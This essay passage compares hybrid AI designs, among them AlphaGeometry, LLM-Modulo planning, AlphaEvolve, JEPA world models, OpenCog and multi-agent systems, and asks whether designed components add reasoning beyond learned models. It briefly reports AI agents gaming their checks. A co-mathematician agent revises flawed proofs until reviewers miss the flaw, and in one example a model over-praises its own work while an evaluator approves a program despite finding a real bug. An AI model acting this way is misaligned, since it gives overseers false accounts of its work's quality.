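| A network proposes and a symbolic engine proves | Suggest ideas | The rules of deduction | Suggestions |
| A language model with outside checkers | Write plans or programs | The checks and the loop | Candidates one way, errors or scores the other |
| Learned modules in a fixed layout | Perceive, predict and choose actions | The layout and the basic drives | Lists of numbers that summarise the world |
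| Networks inside a cognitive architecture | Turn text and images into statements | A shared memory and ways of reasoning over it | Statements, often with probabilities |
| Many services or agents | Each do one kind of job | The division of labour | Requests and results |

### A network proposes and a symbolic engine proves

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry proves theorems in plane geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes its two main parts. A symbolic engine applies rules such as "if two triangles have three pairs of equal sides, their angles match" until nothing new follows. A small language model with 151 million weights adds points to the diagram.

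Take a triangle ABC in which AB = AC. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal.

1. The engine applies its rules to the premise, doesn't reach the conclusion and stops.
2. The network reads the problem and writes one new construction: let D be the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine starts again with two more facts, that BD = DC and that B, D and C lie on one line.
4. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, because they share the side AD. Their angles at B and C must therefore be equal, which completes the proof.

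On harder problems the network may have to add several points. There are infinitely many ways to place a point, and the engine has no rule for choosing one. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) lists large search spaces first among the weaknesses of purely symbolic systems, and the network is there to address that weakness. Because the engine does all the deducing, a useless point from the network wastes time but can't make a proof invalid.

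The engine also does algebra on angles, lengths and ratios. For example, it derives b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, since b and d both equal half of a + c.

The engine that works with the network also produced its training data, which included no human proofs. The researchers generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, ran the engine on them and traced each conclusion back to the premises it needed. Some proofs used a point that the conclusion didn't mention, and the network learned from these which additions are useful. After removing duplicates, the team had 100 million proofs, of which about 9 million contained such a point.

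Trinh and colleagues tested several combinations on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Set-up | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Engine with geometric rules only | 7 |
| Engine with algebra added | 14 |
| Full engine, with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Full engine, with human rules for adding points | 18 |
| Full engine, with the trained network | 25 |

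The network therefore added 11 problems to the engine's 14. But the human-designed algebra had already doubled the engine's score, and further design would have helped too. Later in 2024, Shiven Sinha and colleagues combined the same kind of engine with Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s, and solved 21 of the 30 problems on a laptop without any learning. The ablation shows that both parts of AlphaGeometry contributed, but it doesn't show that a network was needed to get past 18.

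The designed part is supposed to make deductions that stay valid however unfamiliar the diagram is. It can do this only where people have described the subject completely in symbols. AlphaGeometry's language could express about three quarters of the olympiad's geometry problems, but not others, including geometric inequalities. To apply the method to another field, someone has to supply a formal language for the field's objects, a generator of random premises, a deduction engine and a way of tracing conclusions back to their premises.

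Even in mathematics this is a lot of work. DeepMind's later system AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a general language that lets a computer check them. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* reports that Lean's library lacked so much olympiad geometry that many questions were impractical to state, so the team used AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry problems. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems of the 2024 olympiad into Lean by hand. Nobody could translate the question of whether a shop should open a second branch in this way, because it has no agreed list of premises and rules.

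### A language model with outside checkers

In other systems the designed part only checks answers. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues propose having a language model guess plans and separate programs check them.

Suppose block A sits on block B, and the goal is to have B on top of A. The model might propose picking up B and putting it on A. A checker with a formal description of the permitted moves finds that B can't be picked up while A is on it. A controller turns this error into a new prompt, and the model then proposes putting A on the table first. The loop returns a plan only when every correctness checker accepts it. Other checkers, which may be language models, can judge softer qualities such as style.

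The model also translates each plan into the format that a checker needs and helps an expert write down the permitted moves. People take part once for each domain and once for each problem, but they stay out of the loop, where repeated hints could reveal the answer.

Every plan that passes the checkers is correct according to their description of the world. But the loop isn't guaranteed to find a plan, because the model has to propose it first. With GPT-4-era models, the loop solved 82% of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds, and 70% of delivery problems. GPT-4 by itself solved about 34% of the block problems. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 34% chance of success, 15 attempts would solve 99.8% of them. The loop solved far fewer, which suggests that for some problems the model hardly ever proposed a correct plan, even with feedback.

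When the researchers disguised the problems by giving the blocks and actions misleading names, the loop solved only about 10% of them, although its checker worked exactly as well as before. A checker only filters ideas, so the system still needs somebody or something else to supply them.

The paper's title is now out of date. In September 2024, members of the same group reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the block problems by itself and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The argument about guarantees still holds, because even a model that is nearly always right gives no proof that a particular plan will work.

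AlphaEvolve applies a similar loop to computer programs, with a score in place of a yes or no. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user describes the problem in words and supplies a simple starting program and, typically, an evaluator that scores programs. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, and a language model changes some of the better ones to make new candidates. The evaluator scores these candidates, and the best are used in the next round.

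One problem in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) was to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions. The evaluator only has to check that every outer sphere touches the central one and that no two overlap. The paper reports an arrangement of 593 spheres, a new record. A computer can easily check all 175,528 pairs, but this doesn't prove that a 594th sphere is impossible. The system also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. On more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

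AlphaEvolve is also in practical use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that engineers regularly use it to help design the company's AI chips, and that it improved a network for managing electricity grids, raising the share of cases with workable solutions from 14% to over 88%. These are Google's own figures, but they are better evidence than a diagram of a future architecture because the system exists and other companies are using it.

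Outside checkers are meant to make a system reliable and, in AlphaEvolve's case, to guide improvement, but they are hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. An evaluator that tests a condition at only a thousand points may reward a program that meets it only at those points. A checker for a history book or a marriage proposal could catch spelling mistakes but not determine whether the result was any good.

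### LeCun's learned modules in a fixed layout

Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", puts his world model inside a larger agent. On the slides for a talk that April, LeCun (2022) lists six modules:

- **Perception** estimates the current state of the world.
- **The world model** predicts the states that would follow from imagined actions.
- **The cost module** computes the agent's "discomfort" as a single number.
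- **The actor** looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost.
- **Short-term memory** stores states and their costs.
- **The configurator** adjusts the other modules for the task at hand.

Perception sends the world model a list of numbers that summarises the present. The actor proposes sequences of actions, the world model predicts the future that would follow from each, and the cost module scores those futures. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

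Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that planning can use the slope of the cost, which passes back through the other modules. For example, a robot stands at position 4 on a track, and its cost is the squared distance from position 10. Its world model predicts that a move of size a will take it to 4 + a, so the predicted cost is

(4 + a − 10)² = (a − 6)²

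The slope is 2(a − 6). At a = 0, the cost is 36 and the slope is −12. Subtracting a quarter of the slope from a gives a = 3, which lowers the cost to 9. Another step gives a = 4.5 and a cost of 2.25. This is gradient descent again, but it adjusts the imagined action, not the network's weights.

LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, is his way of training the world model. It handles a pair of inputs x and y, such as the present and the next moment of a video:

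1. One encoder turns x into a summary sₓ, and another turns y into a summary s_y.
2. A predictor estimates s_y from sₓ. It can also take a variable z, which stands for whatever x leaves open, such as which way a car will turn.
3. Training reduces the distance between the predicted summary and the real one:

E = distance(s_y, predictor(sₓ, z))

The encoders can leave out unpredictable details, but they could also leave out everything. If both encoders output zero for every input, prediction is perfect but the summaries contain no information about the input. LeCun's preferred remedy penalises summaries that are too alike across different inputs, and numbers within a summary that repeat the same information. A hierarchical version adds a second level, which makes rougher predictions over longer periods.

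The general ability is supposed to come from planning with one world model that the configurator can adapt to many tasks. People design the layout, but the modules learn most of what they do. The one important exception is part of the cost module. According to course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), this module combines a critic, which learns to predict future costs, with an intrinsic cost, which never changes and contains basic drives such as not wasting energy. Because the modules learn everything else they do, the design fits claim 2, that deep learning will suffice, better than claim 4.

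Researchers have built some of the pieces. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from under 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the desired result, the program searched for actions that it predicted would lead to a scene whose summary was close to the picture's. A robot arm using this method picked up and placed objects in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. This tested perception, prediction and planning together. The system had no configurator, though, and its only drive was to match a picture.

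The configurator is the largest gap, because LeCun's paper left open how it could learn to break a complex task into smaller ones, an ability that is much of what people mean by general intelligence. Planning can also exploit mistakes in the world model. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can pass through a wall, the actor may choose that route because its predicted cost is low. Somebody also has to write the intrinsic cost. Energy use is easy to measure, but helpfulness is about as hard to specify as what makes a history book good.

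### Networks inside a cognitive architecture

A cognitive architecture is a general plan for a mind, with parts for memory, attention, reasoning and learning. Ben Goertzel's OpenCog Hyperon is an architecture built around a shared store of knowledge called the Atomspace. It holds facts, goals and programs as a web of linked symbols, so one program can inspect or rewrite another. A neural network might process a document or a photograph and add statements to the store, and logical reasoning or an evolutionary search can then work on them.

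One of the reasoning methods, Probabilistic Logic Networks, attaches probabilities to statements. Suppose an image network reports that 90% of the animals in some photographs are dogs. The store also says that 80% of dogs bark, that 20% of all animals are dogs and that 30% of all animals bark (the numbers are invented). Dogs that bark make up 16% of all animals, so the other barking animals make up 14%. As 80% of animals aren't dogs, 14/80 = 17.5% of those bark. The estimate for the photographs is

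0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.175 ≈ 0.74

The network supplied the 90%, and the logic did the rest of the calculation. The calculation assumes that the dogs in the photographs are typical, and it would be badly wrong if they were all basenjis, which rarely bark.

Goertzel expects general ability to come from what he calls cognitive synergy, in which the parts of a system help one another. A learned model could pick out the promising steps when a logical search has ten thousand possible next steps, and logical reasoning could check the model's doubtful answers. Hyperon's developers released an early version of the software in 2024, but the case for it still rests far more on this theory than on test results. Many modules sharing one memory might produce synergy, but they might also fill the memory with contradictory statements that no module can resolve.

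Gary Marcus's hybrid proposal, *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), is more a list of requirements than a detailed design. He asks for an architecture that combines networks with operations on symbols, a large body of knowledge, some of it abstract and causal, and a way to reason with that knowledge. He also wants cognitive models, which are explicit records of a situation that the system updates as events happen. If Ann puts her keys in a drawer and Bob secretly moves them to a coat, the record should show that the keys are in the coat and that Ann thinks they are in the drawer. General ability would come from applying the same knowledge and reasoning to any situation the system can represent.

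One of Marcus's examples is Cyc, a project that began in 1984 to write common sense down as logic. Cyc could draw sensible conclusions about what the characters in *Romeo and Juliet* believed, but people had to translate the story into its formal language first. A language model could now attempt that translation, but the logic can't be used to check whether the translation is faithful. If the model writes that Juliet is dead when she has only taken a sleeping potion, Cyc will draw valid conclusions from a false premise.

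Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, identifies three obstacles to building hybrids on the scale of an LLM. Experts can write the rules of a narrow field, but a symbolic system covering everything that an LLM covers is out of reach by hand, as Cyc demonstrated. Most existing hybrids also follow a fixed sequence of steps that suits only one task. Finally, it's unclear where the learned part should stop. Whether two words are near-synonyms is a matter of degree, which suits a network, while the syntax of a program is either right or wrong and suits rules. Most real questions mix the two. (A judge has to decide whether a scooter counts as a "vehicle" before the rule about vehicles is any use.)

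Yang wants a hybrid so that people can inspect and correct its intermediate values, a reason that has nothing to do with reaching AGI. In a customer service example, the system exposes the refund amount explicitly, so the company can correct it before any money moves. That is a good reason to build hybrids even if a pure network is just as capable, so they may become common without proving Marcus right about AGI.

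### Many services or agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that a growing collection of programs, each with a limited task, could have general ability without any single program having it. He called this Comprehensive AI Services. If a hospital needed software for an unusual kind of scan, one service would gather examples, another would train a model and a third would test it, and the result would join the collection. The collection would be general because it could keep producing new services, including better ones for developing services. Drexler also thought this would be safer than a single agent with long-term goals of its own.

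By 2026, software that divides a job among several AI agents was common, especially for programming and research. The agents are often copies of the same general model with different instructions and tools, so the system gets most of its breadth from the model, whereas in Drexler's picture the breadth comes from the division of labour.

*Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims that dividing work among specialist models has a mathematical advantage. Its first argument is that a single model has to compromise between tasks. Suppose a model has one weight w, and its errors on two tasks are (w − 1)² and (w − 3)². Two specialists, one with w = 1 and the other with w = 3, would make no error. A shared model does best on average with w = 2, which leaves an error of 1 on each task. The paper calls this the Average Trap.

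The example works because the model has only one weight. A large network can distinguish translation from addition by its input and use different parts of itself for each. Liao and colleagues answer that some conflict remains whenever two tasks push the same weights in different directions. That seems right, but it doesn't establish whether the remaining loss is large enough to matter.

Their second argument concerns the amount of data. If N is the number of training examples, they estimate the errors, leaving out constants, as

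single model: N^(−1/D)

K specialists: K × N^(−1/d)

D is the number of dimensions of the whole problem, and d is the number for the hardest specialist task. With D = 20, d = 5 and K = 10, the single model has the lower error after a million examples, at 0.50 compared with 0.63 for the specialists. After ten billion examples, the specialists' error is much lower, at 0.10 compared with 0.32 for the single model.

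Most of this advantage comes from the assumptions. Liao and colleagues suppose that real data lie on separate low-dimensional surfaces, but they use this only in their estimate for the specialists. Their estimate for the single model treats its data as if they could lie anywhere in all 20 dimensions. But Ryumei Nakada and Masaaki Imaizumi proved in 2020 that a deep network's error can depend on the lower dimension of the data, even when the network isn't given that dimension. The estimate for the specialists also assumes that almost every task reaches the right one. Liao and colleagues do analyse routing mistakes separately, and find that beyond a certain number of specialists, adding more makes the results worse.

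They also acknowledge that systems of many agents often fail in practice, through poor design, misunderstandings between agents and weak checking of results. They blame how the agents are arranged, not the idea itself. Another explanation is that some jobs don't divide well. One agent might plan a wedding for 200 guests while another books a room for 80, and each could do excellent work by its own instructions. Noticing the problem requires understanding the whole job, which is close to the general ability the arrangement was supposed to provide.

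Liao and colleagues make two further points that weaken the case for human design. They accept that a mixture-of-experts network, a single network that learns to send each input to some of its parts, already has the kind of routing their theory supports. They also want researchers to find ways to discover the best arrangement of agents automatically, because most current systems are fixed sequences that people chose. If that succeeded, the system would learn its division of labour too, and the design would be closer to claim 3, that some form of machine learning will suffice, than to claim 4.

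## Do combined systems do better than the learned model alone?

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, allows an unusually clean comparison between a network and a designed system built around it. The network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested the same trained network with and without search. Without search, the network played the move to which it gave the highest probability. In the full program, a human-written search procedure used the network to look ahead for five seconds before each move.

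The search repeatedly follows a line of moves from the current position. At each point it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

- Q is the average of the network's estimates for the positions that the search has reached through this move.
- P is the probability that the network gave the move at first glance.
- N is the number of times the search has already tried it.

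Suppose the network gives a capture a high prior probability, P, but rates the position a few moves later as nearly lost. The search visits the capture early because P is high. Then the poor rating lowers Q, and the search spends its remaining time on other moves.

The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the full program had 5,185. If two players' ratings differ by d points, the stronger one should win with probability

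1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a gap of 200 points, the stronger player wins about three games in four. With a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win roughly one game in 200,000. Nobody played that many games; the figure is calculated from ratings, which are based on games among several programs of different strengths. The network alone was still nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which used search and beat the European champion in 2015.

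The comparison holds the network's weights fixed, but not the amount of computation, since the search evaluates many positions for each move. Without the search, though, extra computation would have been almost useless, because running the network a thousand times on one position gives essentially the same answer each time. During training, the network also learned to match the moves that the search preferred, so even the score for the network alone depends heavily on the designed part of the system.

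### Computation, information and structure

A combined system can beat its model for three reasons. Suppose a model has to decide whether 40 crates fit into a lorry.

- **More computation:** it works out the answer ten times and gives the most common result.
- **Better information:** it looks up the exact size of the crates, or keeps notes of the arrangements it has ruled out.
- **Structure that supplies missing reasoning:** it passes the sizes to a packing program, which tries the arrangements systematically.

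Only the packing program clearly supports claim 4, that AGI will need designed parts that do some of the thinking. Measuring what the program contributes requires testing the model alone with the same amount of computing and the same information, which published comparisons rarely do.

### The Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 DeepMind tested AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, with full marks on the four problems they solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024), but the combined system took two to three days.

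A year later the leading entries used neither Lean nor a geometry engine. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, which the olympiad's president confirmed (Dawn, 2025). OpenAI claimed the same score for an experimental model. OpenAI's Alexander Wei said the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*). The programmer Simon Willison found Google's result much more impressive than its 2024 result, because a single model had met the time limit and nobody had to translate the problems first.

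| Year | Entry | Language of the proofs | Points | Gold threshold | Who graded it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Formal | 28 | 29 | Mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | Ordinary | 35 | 35 | The olympiad's coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | Ordinary | 35 | 35 | Former medallists, for OpenAI |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | Not stated | 42 | 29 | The organisers |
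| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | Not stated | 42 | 29 | The organisers |

The companies themselves announced the perfect scores of 2026. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that the companies got the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and that only seven of the 666 contestants got full marks. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credits Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, with the first perfect score.

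Deedy Das, an investor, then said four more systems had scored 42 in his own test. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) notes that agents based on Claude graded those answers, while the organisers graded only the two Chinese entries. It is also unclear how much of Huawei's result came from the model. A web page titled *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score* describes the entry as an agent system that used tools, but the page is unsigned and therefore weak evidence.

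These results show that olympiad mathematics doesn't require a geometry engine or a formal language, which few people would have assumed in 2024. They don't show that these tools had stopped being useful, because both the models and the problems changed between the contests. Nobody reported how the 2025 models would have done with Lean. Deep Think also follows several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers, so it is more than a bare network.

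A better-controlled comparison came from outside the big laboratories. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly released competitions, found that publicly available models scored below 40% on the 2025 problems. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then put three of those models through a loop of writing a proof, checking it for errors and revising it. Each model solved five of the six problems this way, but got only 21% to 38% of the points when it submitted the best of 32 separate attempts instead.

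More computation alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, since the control had 32 attempts, though the budgets weren't equal. The loop added organised criticism, but the critic was the same model, so the loop seems to have drawn out reasoning that the model could already do. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* similarly interpreted Deep Think's gold medal as realising potential that earlier models already had.

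Formal proof is still in use. The start-up Axiom reported in *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) that its AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a university contest, in Lean, eight of them within the exam time. Zhao (2026) quotes Axiom's heading that a geometry engine "Is Not A Must-Have" in a Lean forum discussion, *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*. AxiomProver, though built around formal proof, did without the geometry engine but kept Lean for checking. A model that gets better at finding proofs may make an engine that finds them unnecessary, but its proofs still have to be checked.

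### GPT-6 Astra with and without its memory

By contrast, changing the software around GPT-6 Astra (its harness) made a huge difference to its results on the ARC-AGI-3 games without adding a reasoner. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and replaces a conversation with a summary when it gets too long (compaction).

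ARC Prize ran both at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
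| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The difference is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. More computation can't explain the difference, because the adapter runs cost less at every setting. On games that both harnesses solved at the same effort level, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

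OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output tokens fell to a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

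The adapter raised the score by more than 60 points even in the row with no reasoning effort, which is puzzling. If that setting really turns private reasoning off, there was none for the adapter to preserve, so most of the gain in that row must come from keeping a fuller record of the conversation.

The adapter gives the model its own record of what it has seen and thought, but no game rules, planner or logic engine. OpenAI also trains its models with these settings, so the Standard harness makes them work in an unfamiliar way. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a common basis for comparing companies, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under it. That's reasonable for a test, but people would also do badly if they forgot everything they hadn't written down after each move. The 37 points that Astra lost on the Standard harness are therefore poor evidence that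 learned models need a designed reasoner. They do show that a score measures a model together with its software. The Next Web admitted that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness.

### Google's AI co-mathematician

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician differs from a learned model alone in several ways. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace in which a coordinating agent divides a research problem among other agents, which search the literature, write code and attempt proofs. An agent can't mark code as finished until the code passes its tests and a reviewer agent accepts it. All of a report's reviewer agents must also approve it.

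On Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, the co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, had scored 19%. The result is credible because Epoch AI entered the problems itself and the developers never saw them. But Gemini had run in Epoch's harness with a token limit, while the co-mathematician had no token limit and up to 48 hours per problem. It could also use Deep Think, unlike the base model.

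More computation might account for a surprisingly large part of the difference. If every problem had an independent 19% chance per attempt, and a perfect judge could pick out a correct answer, three attempts would be enough to reach

1 − 0.81³ ≈ 47%

Three attempts might not have matched the system, because real attempts aren't independent and there was no perfect judge. But we can't conclude much from the 48% until somebody gives the base model a similar budget.

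Examples from a separate internal test show what else may have helped. On a tiling problem, the system rewrote the core of the question as a list of true-or-false conditions and gave it to a solver, which is designed reasoning in the strict sense. The models without the workspace tried a purely theoretical solution, which was far harder. On a problem in representation theory, the system looked up the exact statement of a theorem, while the other models relied on more general theorems and couldn't match their conditions to the problem. On a combinatorics problem, reviewers caught logical errors that the other models also made. Zheng and colleagues chose these examples and didn't measure how many of the additional solutions came from each feature.

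Nor does the gain support the case that Liao and colleagues make for specialists, since many of the agents are the same Gemini model.

The reviewers can also make things worse. Zheng and colleagues report that an agent sometimes revises a flawed proof until the reviewers no longer notice the flaw. If the reviewers overlooked a fatal error 5% of the time, independently in each round, an agent that kept resubmitting would have about a 40% chance of getting the bad proof through within ten rounds (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In other cases the agents never agree, and the argument gets steadily less sensible. A Lean checker would have neither problem, but somebody would first have to write the mathematics in Lean.

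Some of the best results also needed a human reviewer. The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open question about finite groups. A reviewer agent rejected its proof, but Lackenby saw a clever strategy in it and knew how to fill the gap. This is good evidence that the system is useful to a mathematician, but it doesn't show much about what the system can do without one.

### Comparisons at equal model size

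Another approach is to compare a language model that has a symbolic reasoner with one of about the same size that doesn't. *REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the combined systems were consistently more accurate on tests of complex reasoning, mathematics and question answering. Smaller combined systems also matched or beat much larger commercial models.

Systems of equal size can use different amounts of computation. In AlphaGeometry, one of the systems that Wan and colleagues profiled, the symbolic part took about 64% of the running time, which a count of the network's weights leaves out. The systems are also specialised for particular kinds of problem, such as geometry or logic, whereas a general model has to handle all of them. And *REASON* proposes hardware that speeds up symbolic reasoning, so its authors had an incentive to choose systems in which such reasoning does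 well.

A 2023 experiment with LINC, another of the systems they profiled, is more informative because it tested the same model with and without a theorem prover. Theo Olausson and colleagues at MIT had GPT-4 translate logic puzzles into formal statements, from which the prover derived the answer. On ProofWriter, a set of artificially generated puzzles, the combination scored 26 points higher than GPT-4 reasoning step by step in words. On FOLIO, whose puzzles people wrote in more natural English, it did about as well as GPT-4 alone. The prover's logic was equally good on both sets, so the advantage probably disappeared because natural English is harder to translate faithfully.

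| Comparison | What stayed the same | Computation | Added information | Added structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero with and without search | Network | Much more | The consequences of each move under the rules | Search |
| Public models in Huang and Yang's loop | Model and problems | Not matched, but the control had 32 attempts | None | Criticism by the same model |
| GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses | Model and games | Less | Memory | None |
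| AI co-mathematician and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Main model and problems | More, with no token limit | Papers and files | Solvers, reviewers and division of work |
| Combined systems in *REASON* | Approximate model size | Not matched | Varies | Symbolic and probabilistic reasoning |
| GPT-4 with and without LINC's prover | Model and puzzles | Not matched | None | Theorem prover |

LINC and the AlphaGeometry experiment in which GPT-4 solved nothing without the engine come closest to isolating the effect of designed reasoning, though none of these comparisons does so perfectly. AlphaGo Zero's search is also a strong case, because the additional computation was of little use without it. All three used networks that are now old, on problems with exact rules.

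### Does the advantage shrink as models improve?

Combined systems usually do better than the learned model alone on fixed tasks. But o1-preview, a later model than GPT-4, did better alone on block-stacking problems than GPT-4 had done with outside checkers. The co-mathematician's 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4 was a record in May 2026, but by September Astra had solved nearly all of the corrected set. In Huang and Yang's experiment, all three models solved five problems when used in the combined system, so the model that was weakest alone gained the most.

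This is partly arithmetic, since a model that already scores 98% can gain at most two points from any tool, however valuable the tool might be on harder problems. One can allow for this by measuring how much of the remaining shortfall a system removes. Retained reasoning and compaction removed 29% of Sol's shortfall on ARC-AGI-3, but 96% of Astra's at maximum effort. Sol played the public games and Astra the semi-private ones, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, they don't suggest that a better model has less use for memory, and a model that understands a game better may well have more worth remembering.

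Most published tests can't show whether combined systems do better than the learned model alone, because they vary either the model or the system. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, from the company that makes the Cline coding agent, tested eight models on the 2026 olympiad problems in the same software. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold threshold, at about a 140th of the cost of Claude Fable 5. The test didn't include a run without the software, so it doesn't show how much the software contributed.

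A network can also learn from a designed part, which the finished system then no longer needs. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play chess at grandmaster level in fast online games without any search. They trained it on positions that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, had evaluated by searching, so its training still depended on a designed reasoner.

Astra built some of its structure without such a teacher. While playing ARC-AGI-3, it made up its own shorthand for each game to record rules, coordinates and plans such as "retract10 to2". ARC Prize describes the result as a compact symbolic model of the game. The designers of a hybrid system would normally supply that notation.

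## Is the middle view a stable position?

According to claim 4, AGI will need both machine-learned components and at least one human-designed component that does some of the thinking. A critic could say this isn't a separate position, because every system that fits the description will turn out to support either the believers or the disbelievers.

### The dilemma

1. Suppose an AGI has a learned part and a designed part.
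2. One of the two supplies its general ability.
3. If the learned part supplies it, the designed part is equipment, like an accountant's calculator, and the believers are right.
4. If the designed part supplies it, learning only gives the system eyes and ears, and the disbelievers are right.
5. So the middle view collapses into one of the others.

Step 4 weakens claim 4 less than it seems to. A disbeliever is someone who thinks machine learning isn't enough, and everyone who holds claim 4 already thinks that. Gary Marcus would be pleased if the reasoning in the first AGI came from a logic engine and the network only recognised objects. He would still disagree with Landgrebe and Smith, who think no machine could have general intelligence. Step 3 is the real threat to claim 4, because the designed part might turn out to be only a calculator.

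Step 2 is the hidden premise. Suppose a puzzle has 10¹² possible answers. A proposer guesses the right one once in 500 tries but can't recognise it, so if it has to hand in a single guess it succeeds 0.2% of the time. A checker recognises the right answer immediately but has no ideas of its own. At a thousand answers a second, it could need 32 years to go through them all. If the checker tests 2,000 of the proposer's guesses, which takes it two seconds, the chance of success is

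1 − (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

Removing either part reduces the success rate to almost nothing. If we credit each part with the success that is lost without it, the two credits add up to nearly twice the total success. There is no answer here to which part supplies the ability, so step 2 is false as a general principle.

This pair can solve only one puzzle, though. A proposer and a checker succeed only on problems where the proposer is sometimes right and the checker can recognize when it is. AlphaGeometry would still be limited to geometry if its network had read every book, because its checker works only on geometry. A general system of this kind needs a checker that can judge business plans and history books as well as proofs, and only learned checkers have anything like that range.

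In March 2026 Anthropic described a system of this sort. One of its engineers asked the model Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games. Working alone, the model produced something that looked fine, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. The engineer then divided the work among three agents. A planner expanded the request into a specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator clicked through the running program and reported bugs. This time the game worked, although it cost more than 20 times as much. (It's one example, and the engineer judged the results.)

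Separating the evaluator from the generator mattered because the model praised its own work too readily. The evaluator was also too lenient at first. It would find a real bug, then give reasons to approve the program anyway. But the engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

All three agents were language models, so here ability arose from interaction without a hand-designed reasoner. Liao and colleagues also define their agents as learnable functions. The interaction reply therefore defeats step 2, but it doesn't establish claim 4, because a system can need several parts without needing people to design any of them.

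A narrow designed part could still be indispensable. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus to treat his epilepsy. His IQ score didn't fall, but he could no longer form lasting memories of new events, which would rule out most jobs. Nobody thinks general intelligence is located in the hippocampus, but people need one to do the full range of human work. A designed memory or logic engine might have a similar role in an AGI. Claim 4 would then be true if learning couldn't supply a substitute, which only experiments can determine.

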